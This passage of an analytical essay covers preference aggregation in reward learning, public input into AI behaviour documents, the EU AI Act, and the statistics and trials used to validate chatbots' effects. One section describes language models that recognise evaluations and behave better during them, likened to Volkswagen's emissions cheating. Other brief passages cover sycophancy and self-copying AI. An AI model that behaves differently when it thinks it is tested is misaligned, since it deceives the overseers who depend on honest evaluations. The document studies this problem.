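Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard reward learning can violate Arrow's condition about unanimity, which looks like the easiest of his conditions to meet. They study reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model should satisfy Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the model ranks the preferred answer higher. It should also satisfy pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if it can. They show that the usual training loss, and a broad family of similar ones, fails both tests for some sets of answers and raters.

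The model can go against a preference that all the raters share. In a small invented example, all the raters like clarity, but 60 per cent like bluntness and 40 per cent strongly dislike it.

| Answer | Bluntness | Clarity | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 101 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 100 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Everyone prefers P to Q, which is equally blunt but slightly less clear. But fitting the standard loss to all the comparisons gives a weight of about 0.29 to each point of bluntness and −0.0007 to each mark of clarity, so Q scores slightly higher than P. The raters split 60 to 40 on every other pair, and the loss for those pairs is lowest when their gaps in score are equal. P and Q are twice as far from S in bluntness as from R, and a negative weight on clarity makes the gaps more equal by narrowing the one between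 them and S. The unanimous preference for P has little influence because P and Q differ by only one mark of clarity.

These results show that such failures exist, but not that they are common, and Ge and colleagues stress that their work is theoretical. A model that could give each answer any score would respect unanimous preferences, but it couldn't score an answer it had never seen. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the failure to more flexible models.

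Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that passes both tests. It ranks answers by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, and allows only rankings that agree with every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that fails the two tests less often than the usual linear method on synthetic and real preference data. Developers can therefore reduce this problem with better methods, whereas a voting cycle reflects a real disagreement among people.

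### Ways to handle disagreement

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose a voting rule openly instead of letting a training loss determine it. For each prompt, a jury could rank the possible answers, and an explicit rule would combine the rankings before training. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the developer could combine the predictions for a sample that represents everyone with a stake in the system. Other people would need to speak for small children and animals.

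This would let outsiders see the rule and argue about it. In the grant example, a developer could also give poorer students their proper share of the votes, though not extra weight for how much they stand to lose. But predicted ratings may be least accurate for groups that supplied few real ratings, and the families on the quiet street would appear in the sample only if somebody had thought to include them.

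Other researchers would rather not force one answer on everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism, which the table applies to the question of whether eating meat is wrong.

| Kind | What the model does | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Sets out the main positions and their reasons | Somebody decides what is reasonable |
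| Steerable | Answers from a particular perspective on request | Answers as a Jain or a cattle farmer might | Users may hear only their own views |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Says yes 30 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of people do | It reproduces the population's prejudices |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for building steerable models, including reward models that adapt to each user, and opinion surveys that test whether a model's answers match a population's. Pluralism works best when people can differ without affecting each other. A model can write different poems for two users, but everyone on a quiet street has to live with the same decision about whether a car drives down it. Similarly, when a user asks about a quarrel, steering the model towards that user's views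 does nothing for the other person involved. The system may also have partly shaped the user's views.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences should be the target at all. It proposes that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that developers should treat people's preferences as evidence about those standards. In the grant example, a developer could ask raters what a good admissions adviser would say instead of which answer they like. Richer students might then choose B, because a good adviser tells students about financial aid even if most of them find it tedious. But the standards for a role can be disputed too. Doctors disagree about how bluntly to deliver bad news. A general-purpose assistant also has to fill many roles, some of which have no tradition to draw on.

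The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that AI systems should follow principles chosen by a fair process. They start from the idea that developers owe a justification to everyone their systems affect, including people with very different values. A system's helpfulness to its user gives a bystander no reason to accept the result. A fair process can, just as people accept elections and court rulings that go against them if they think the procedure was fair.

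Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. This is true, but moving the problem may still be progress, since people who disagree about eating meat can often agree on how to run a vote. It is harder to say who should vote on a chatbot that people use in almost every country, because AI companies have nothing comparable to the citizenship rules used in national elections.

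### Political choices that look technical

"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" questions whether designers should be the ones to settle such matters. Dobbe and colleagues take the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The options in a hard choice differ in kind and neither is better overall, but which one a person picks may matter a great deal. Setting Rekognition's confidence threshold is plausibly such a choice. A lower threshold finds more suspects but also wrongly matches more innocent people. Engineers can measure both effects, but they can't measure how many false matches one arrest is worth. The software still needs a threshold, so whoever sets it makes a political decision, perhaps without noticing.

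Dobbe and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. A system could in principle learn a community's settled norm from people's behaviour, but if the technology creates a situation for which no norm exists yet, the system has no norm to learn until people work one out. They therefore want developers to give the people a system affects ways to object during design, training and use, and to treat objections as possible signs that the specification is wrong. Averaging ratings instead turns an objection into a slightly lower score.

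Organised groups can dominate deliberation, and a company that waits for agreement may never release anything. But a developer that can't get agreement can still state which choice it made and who is likely to lose from it.

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Many papers didn't clearly define whose values they meant, and few justified their choices with a theory. When annotators labelled each paper's goal, the most common label was "underspecified". The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some papers may have been clearer in the main text, but Dönmez and Falenska found similar gaps in the papers they read closely.

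Some AI safety researchers also warn of "pluralism washing", in which technical work on diverse values distracts from who holds power. A company could truthfully report that its model reflects opinions from dozens of countries while keeping every decision about the product to itself.

### Public consultations on behaviour documents

Developers have made a few attempts to let the public influence their documents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Researchers trained a model on each document, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

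The organisers selected statements with support across groups with different opinions. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the questions on which people most need a fair procedure. The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. For the much longer constitution of January 2026, it sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but did not hold a comparable public vote.

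OpenAI published the results of its collective alignment exercise in August 2025. Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and identified where the two rankings differed. It reported that participants largely agreed with the Model Spec. Staff turned the differences into proposed amendments and decided which to adopt.

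The amendments mostly clarified existing principles. OpenAI did not adopt two changes that would have made the document more permissive about political material tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. It cited the risks of large-scale political targeting and said it needed to do more work before allowing erotica. Both decisions may well have been right, but they show the exercise was advisory. In early 2026 OpenAI followed it with CoVal, a dataset of the criteria people use to judge such answers, but this wasn't a new vote on the Model Spec.

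If OpenAI had drawn its sample of 1,000 people at random, it could have estimated the share of people who hold a view to within about three percentage points. The choice of questions limited the exercise more than the number of participants did. Participants ranked answers, but OpenAI did not ask them to decide whether its own instructions should outrank those of developers and users, or who should have the final say over the text.

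## Why open-ended use and large scale put effects beyond testing

Even if everyone agreed on how a chatbot should behave, its developer would still have to find out whether that behaviour helps people. Unlike the maker of a blood-glucose meter, the chatbot's developer doesn't know in advance who will use the product, for what purpose or in what setting.

Suppose she tried to copy the meter study, which had 350 lay users. If she sorted her model's uses into 50 tasks, 20 kinds of user and 10 settings, such as a classroom or a hospital ward at night, she would have 10,000 combinations. Testing each with 350 people would take 3.5 million people, and the public would find new tasks before she finished. Other companies may also adapt the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the builders of a base model may not know how, or for what purpose,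 others will later fine-tune it.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on "intended purpose", a term from product safety law. The Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider sets out this use in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose.

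These definitions suit a program that ranks job applications. Its provider states that employers will use it to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs, and an assessor can check whether it shortlists suitable people. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a manager using the rankings to decide whom to dismiss. But CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes "intended purpose" as an awkward fit for ChatGPT. ChatGPT has no specific purpose to achieve, so the term gives an assessor very little to check.

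The Act therefore treats general-purpose models separately and defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists extra duties for developers of the most capable models. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include harm to society as a whole.

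The law requires some developers to consider harmful effects on society, but not to show that anyone benefits. It also gives them little guidance on how to assess these effects. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models. The Commission refers developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

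Intended purpose matters again when a company turns a model into a product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the first rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the clarity but describes it as unsettled whether authorities may look beyond the stated purpose to what people actually do with a system.

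A provider can therefore either rule out recruitment use in every document it publishes or accept the duties that come with that use. Ruling it out makes the documents consistent, but a manager can still paste forty CVs into the chatbot and ask for the best five.

### What 10,000 successful tests can show

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and her model passes them all. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

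(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

A model that has a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing each test has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 independent tests without a failure. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95 per cent of the time, so when there are no failures, statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. For any large number of tests n, the limit after no failures is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

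Suppose 1.2 billion people each have one conversation with the model every week. The table shows how many failures the developer's tests would not rule out.

| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per week at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | about 35 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |
| 36 million | 1 in 12 million | 100 |

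A model that has passed 10,000 tests might never fail in wide use, or might fail hundreds of thousands of times a week, and the developer can't tell which from the tests. How much this matters depends on the failure, since a bad recipe spoils one dinner but bad advice about chest pain can kill. People might also have got the same bad advice from a friend or a tired doctor, so the number of failures alone isn't enough to establish that the model does more harm than good.

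Different doctors make different mistakes, so a patient can get a second opinion, but a model that is wrong about a drug interaction is likely to be wrong for everyone who asks. Großmann adds that failures can multiply if AI systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems whose behaviour has drifted from what their developers wanted. He concludes that making each failure rare does not solve the problem in practice.

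Some machines must meet much stricter limits. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2026) says that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. By the same rule, an engineer would have to run the system for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure to demonstrate this by testing alone. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same point about conventional software in 1993, so the difficulty is not unique to AI. But engineers of conventional systems can add evidence from the design by proving facts about the code or testing every branch of it. Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on such methods, argues that AI systems offer no equivalent.

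### Tests that differ from ordinary use

The 3/n rule applies only if the tests are a random sample of what users will do, and they seldom are. Suppose the developer's staff write 10,000 short test conversations, but in actual use one conversation in 100 goes on for hours, and the model fails in one of every 50 of these. That makes 240,000 failures a week, and the developer could write a million more short tests without finding any of them. The example is plausible, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

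She could instead draw her tests at random from real conversations, with users' permission. That sample would be much better, but it would come from people who used last month's model, and a new model may attract different users or lead the same users to ask for different things.

Engineers who can't test everything usually test the hardest cases and assume the easier ones will work, since a bridge that carries forty lorries will also carry one car. Sifakis cites simulations in which this assumption failed for AI driving systems, which handled a difficult traffic situation but not an easier version with fewer obstacles. For the same reason, he gives little weight to the millions of simulated miles that manufacturers report, unless the manufacturers can explain how those miles correspond to the variety of real roads and weather.

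A system may also behave differently because it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look artificial.

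In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Recognising a test may also change a model's behaviour. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, apparently because they recognised the tests. Bengio and colleagues count awareness of being tested among the behaviours that are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

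Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails once in 1,000 conversations when it believes the user is real. In 10,000 tests, the developer will see one failure on average and estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make her more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

### Effects that no single conversation shows

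A developer who could inspect every conversation would still miss some effects. Imagine a town council that invites comments on a new bypass. It normally gets 200 letters, which two clerks read. This year residents use chatbots to help them write, and 20,000 letters arrive, each polite, accurate and sincere. A rater would approve every one, but the clerks can't read them all. Großmann observes that many institutions depend on tasks like letter-writing taking effort, and that AI can overwhelm these institutions just by making the tasks easy.

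Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a milder effect of this kind in an experiment published in 2024. About 300 people wrote very short stories, and readers judged the stories more creative when the writers could get ideas from GPT-4. But those stories were also more similar to one another, which no one could have noticed from reading just one.

Software can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a patrol records ten offences a week wherever it goes. Each week, a program sends the patrol to the district with more recorded offences. If district A starts with 11 and district B with 10, then after ten weeks A has 111 and B still has 10. Every record is accurate, and the program appears to have been right about A from the start. Großmann cites 2018 work by Danielle Ensign and colleagues showing that predictive policing can create this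 kind of runaway feedback loop even when the police record crime accurately wherever they patrol.

When several systems interact, they can produce an absurd result even if each follows a sensible rule. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the second program set its price at 1.2706 times the first one's. Each round of adjustments multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Testing either program against a fixed rival price would have revealed no fault. Sifakis describes a fleet of self-driving taxis that blocked a junction for hours, although each car was following its programming correctly.

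Developers can test systems together, and Bengio and colleagues make this a research priority for AI agents. But 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, and most of the agents will belong to other companies. There is still little evidence on groups of language-model agents. Großmann describes a study by Shen and colleagues, who built simulated organisations from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. Großmann concedes that no such study has shown that the individual agents were fully aligned before they interacted, so they may already have been misaligned.

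Other effects take years to appear. From about 1940, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth would have missed the cancers. Similarly, an AI mathematics tutor that helps an eight-year-old with her homework might make her more or less likely to study engineering at eighteen. If the developer replaces the model every year, it will have done so ten times before anyone can measure that effect.

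Großmann argues against judging alignment by outcomes because they can appear long after a system acts. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have done nothing wrong by the standards of the time. If transformers later caused great harm, people judging the system only by outcomes would condemn it in retrospect. He wants people to fix the target in advance, as a court judging negligence considers what someone could have known at the time. That is a fair way to assign blame, but validation is meant to find out whether a system had the intended effect. For example, the women whose mothers took DES needed to know what the drug had done, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

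### Arguments that validation is impossible in principle

Großmann's claim that alignment is "not solvable" draws partly on theorems from computer science. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved in 2021 that whether a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the correct answer in every case. Such proofs begin by assuming a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever cause harm. Given a harmless program P, one could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, opens the gates of a dam. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so the checker could also tell whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

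Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This result concerns the worst case, however, and chip designers routinely use model checking, the technique for which Sifakis won his award, even though it is also very hard in the worst case. Großmann accepts that restricted systems may be easy to verify, but replies that anyone who wants a general guarantee has to consider the worst case. He is right, though few people expect such a guarantee from a doctor or a bridge.

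More importantly, these theorems are about verification. In the dam example, somebody has already decided that opening the gates counts as harm, and the theorem does not establish whether that decision was correct. Even a perfect checker would have passed a chatbot that flirted with children, because Meta's standards allowed it. A specification may also describe exactly what people need even if nobody can prove that a system meets it.

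Sifakis's argument is closer to validation. He calls a system technical if a mathematical rule can define the correct output for every input, as with a chess program. He considers language models non-technical because a person has to interpret what they write. Testers can still check factual answers, such as the capital of France, but he says evaluations of bias or fairness have "no objective value". In his view, tests of either kind of AI system can reveal faults but never prove their absence. He argues that trust also requires access to the system's knowledge and reasoning, which today's models don't provide.

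The claim about objectivity goes too far, because the physicians who reviewed records at Penda Health had to interpret what they read, yet their judgements were good evidence about the clinicians' errors. Validation also doesn't always require understanding how something works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971. A trial can establish that a drug or a chatbot helps a particular group of people with a particular problem. However, if nobody understands the system well enough to say which cases resemble each other, a good result in a clinic is weak evidence that the system will work in a school, and each new use needs its own trial.

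Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, attacks specifications directly, but only those that stay fixed while a system optimises towards them. He combines three old philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no single ranking can represent them all.
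- A capable system changes the world, and the words in its specification may then no longer mean what their authors had in mind.

Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem runs into another of the problems. For example, a developer can keep several objectives separate instead of combining them on one scale, but the system's own operation may change what those objectives mean.

His example is consent. A developer requires an assistant to get the user's approval before it does anything important. At first this protects the user. After a year of friendly conversation, she trusts the assistant and approves things she would once have questioned. The assistant still meets the requirement, but her approval now protects her less, and the developer had no reason to distinguish the two kinds of approval when writing the specification.

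Developers can revise their specifications, but Spizzirri argues that this replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", since the system optimises towards a fixed target between revisions. Laws also stay fixed between amendments, yet they can work well if the world changes more slowly than parliament amends them. Spizzirri admits that his argument does not prove impossibility, that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and that frequent revision can keep the gap tolerable. The first of his three problems, that preference data can't establish what people ought to want, is also less serious for validation than it sounds, because people can decide on a goal openly and then measure whether a system achieves it.

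Spizzirri would prefer a system whose values keep developing as it interacts with people. That might help with the consent example, but it would make validation harder, because a tester who examined the system's values in March would have no assurance that it held the same ones in June.

Großmann's most general claim is that success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A clear target doesn't ensure that a system meets it, and a system that meets it may still cause harm in combination with others or disrupt the institutions around it. The examples of the textbook prices and the blocked junction show this, because one counterexample refutes a guarantee, but they don't show that systems that work well individually usually combine badly.

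Engineers can also sometimes restore the guarantee by specifying how the parts interact. Two airliners on a collision course might each sensibly decide to climb, so their collision-avoidance systems coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. This works because aviation authorities require compatible equipment and very few aircraft are involved. Nobody has comparable authority over all the chatbots, councils, employers and schools that affect one another, so a developer who has carefully tested her own system can't extend the result to all of them.

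### When people can correct a technology in use

Electricity, cars and the internet spread without anyone first validating their effects on society, and people corrected many of the problems later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" in this sense, and that its effects depend on people and institutions that adapt to it. Großmann agrees but warns that this adaptation can create new risks.

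The history of the car supports both sides. Crashes were obvious, so governments and manufacturers introduced driving tests, seat belts and better roads. In the United States, deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to less than 1.3 in 2023, though more than three million people died on the roads over that period. Leaded petrol took much longer to correct. It went on sale in 1923, and the United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s. Lead cost a great many children a few IQ points each, a loss no parent could have noticed in one child. Cities built around the car are even harder to change, including those whose residents now regret the design.

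Correcting a system while it is in use therefore works best when people can see the harm, they can undo it, and it spreads slowly enough for them to act. The effects of AI differ widely in these respects.

| Effect | Can people see it? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | Yes, within days | The developer can restore the old model, but not a marriage that ended on its advice |
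| Letters written with AI swamp a council | Yes, at once | Yes, the council can change how it takes comments |
| Pupils learn less because chatbots do their homework | Only by comparing them with similar pupils, perhaps years later | Partly, with extra teaching |
| Criminals misuse a model that anyone can download | Sometimes | No, because copies remain in circulation |

The speed of AI adoption is harder to judge. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users in six months of 2025, far faster than people ever bought cars. But many of those users ask it only an occasional question, and a hospital may take years to reorganise its work around a new tool. The normal-technology argument is therefore stronger for changes that institutions have to make deliberately than for habits that individuals can pick up quickly.

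Developers can also influence how reversible their decisions are. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it permanently loses that option. Bengio and colleagues stress that the risks then spread internationally and irreversibly. Such a company needs stronger evidence before release, because it can't withdraw the model if later evidence reveals a problem.

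## Trials, staged release, monitoring and audits

A company that can withdraw its model can also collect evidence in stages and stop when it finds a problem. Drug developers do this, starting with a few closely monitored volunteers, and some AI safety researchers want chatbot developers to do the same.

| Stage | What it can detect | Time needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | Effects on the average participant, such as a change in mood | Weeks or months | Rare harms |
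| Staged release with a comparison group | Large effects, and fairly rare harms | Days or weeks | Slow effects |
| Holdout group that keeps the old version | Slow effects of the new version | Months or years | Effects that reach both groups |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes and new kinds of problem | Hours or weeks | What would have happened without the system |
| Incident reports | Rare and unusual harms | Days for one report, years for a pattern | Harms that nobody connects with the system |
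| Revision of the specification, then retesting | Whether the new rule cures the problem | Weeks or months | Side effects that the retests don't measure |

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a harm affects 1.0 in every 1,000 people a year, and a developer wants to know whether her chatbot raises the rate to 1.5. She randomly assigns people to two equal groups and gives one group the chatbot. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the chatbot makes no difference, and wants an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the trial, of detecting the increase if it is real. The number of people she needs in each group is roughly

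n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The answer is about 78,000 people in each group. About 78 of them would suffer the harm without the chatbot and 118 with it.

| Rate without the chatbot | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per 1,000 | 15 per 1,000 | 7,700 |
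| 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 1.5 per 1,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 per 1,000 | 1.1 per 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.1 per 1,000 | 0.15 per 1,000 | 780,000 |

She can't reduce the number of participants by running a shorter trial. If the harm occurs evenly through the year, a one-month trial of the same size will have a twelfth as many cases, so she would need about 940,000 people in each group.

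A long trial loses participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, only 439 of whom (37.1 per cent) answered again about a year later. At that rate, the developer would have to recruit about 211,000 people per group to finish with 78,000. The people who return may also differ from those who don't, for example if the unhappiest users are the hardest to reach. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but any such correction relies on assumptions about why people left.

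Trials can be much smaller if they compare averages. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the same power and significance level, the developer needs about 15.7/d² people in each. That is about 390 people for a difference of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small. A few hundred people per group are therefore enough to study loneliness or mood, but far too few to study suicide.

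### Trials of chatbots and wellbeing

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran the four-week trial of ChatGPT in which the heaviest users ended up lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Participants could talk about anything, or they received a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped technology. The researchers asked all 981 participants to chat for at least five minutes a day, and the average was 5.3 minutes.

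By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between versions, though all the differences were small. At equal daily use, people using either voice version were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people using text, but these advantages shrank or disappeared among heavier users. People assigned personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those assigned free conversation.

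Comparing people at equal daily use is also misleading, because the version they were given affected how long they talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day therefore matches typical users of the expressive voice with text users who are keener than most, which partly undoes the random assignment.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows why a control group matters. In this six-week trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, loneliness fell during the semester in both the group with the app and the group without it. Without the second group, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of the app. Loneliness fell faster in the group with the app, and only that extra fall is evidence that the app helped. By the sixth week, people with the app also reported more positive feelings,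 by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers counted everyone they had assigned to the app, including people who hardly used it, which avoided inflating the result by excluding those who lost interest.

A control group with nothing to do may be a poor comparison, since any daily activity might cheer people up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the researchers therefore gave some participants the companion chatbot Replika and the others word games. They paid bonuses of up to $10 a week for taking part every day. Such payments reduce dropout but make the trial less like ordinary use, in which people stop when they are bored.

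### Field tests by the US standards institute

*Reality Check* (2025) recommends field testing, in which evaluators observe people using an AI system under partly controlled conditions over several sessions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes field tests in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST wants the tests to show how often people's interactions with a system help or harm someone, and who is affected.

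Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without spoilers. These tasks stand in for more serious ones. For example, a program that gives away the end of a series might also give away private information. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming and people who used them normally. Annotators then assessed the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

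NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk.

| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Field testing: annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: users only | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

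NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Within a column, the results depend heavily on the type of test. The television guide looked worst in ordinary use, which a developer who had tried only the fixed prompts would have missed. The meal planner looked worst on the fixed prompts, and its users saw less risk than the annotators did.

These numbers illustrate the method more than they describe the applications, because NIST had planned far fewer testers for the pilot than for the full evaluation. There were also 111 cases in which an annotator could not tell whether the application had broken one of its rules.

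NIST defines validity in the pilot as how well an application's output met the requirements for its intended use, which is closer to verification than to validation. The questionnaire went a little further and asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but people may not cook what they say they will. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for oversight or certification, so a company can't present a good score as official approval. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this type.

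### Early results that stand in for later ones

An intention to cook is a surrogate outcome, an early and easily measured result that stands in for a later one of real interest. The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what this requires. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. Besides being related to Y, S must satisfy

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The treatment must affect the later outcome (Y) only through the surrogate (S), so that once we know S, knowing which treatment a person received doesn't help us predict Y. A strong correlation between S and Y isn't enough.

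After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats died more often than others, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats, using them as a surrogate for the risk of death. In 1991 Debra Echt and colleagues reported a trial of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1,498 patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs increased mortality, with 63 deaths among patients assigned to them and 26 in a placebo group of nearly the same size.

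Two trials suggest that how people feel after talking to a chatbot is also a poor surrogate. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal.

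After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. Immediately after a conversation, the warm versions also improved people's mood more than the cold ones did. After four weeks, however, emotional health was the same with both versions (the confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better), and social health did not differ significantly. Yet people who had used the warm versions were more interested in having an AI companion in future.

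A developer who chose between the versions after one day would have picked a warm one and expected a benefit that never appeared. Some participants also missed the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern the average hides. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who receive a warm version instead of a cold one. The trial lasted only four weeks, so it can't show whether these people later had trouble giving the chatbot up.

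In a trial of sycophantic chatbots, how people felt after each conversation was a misleading surrogate for the effect on their satisfaction with human contact. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after each conversation than people with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory. In a separate study, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three styles.

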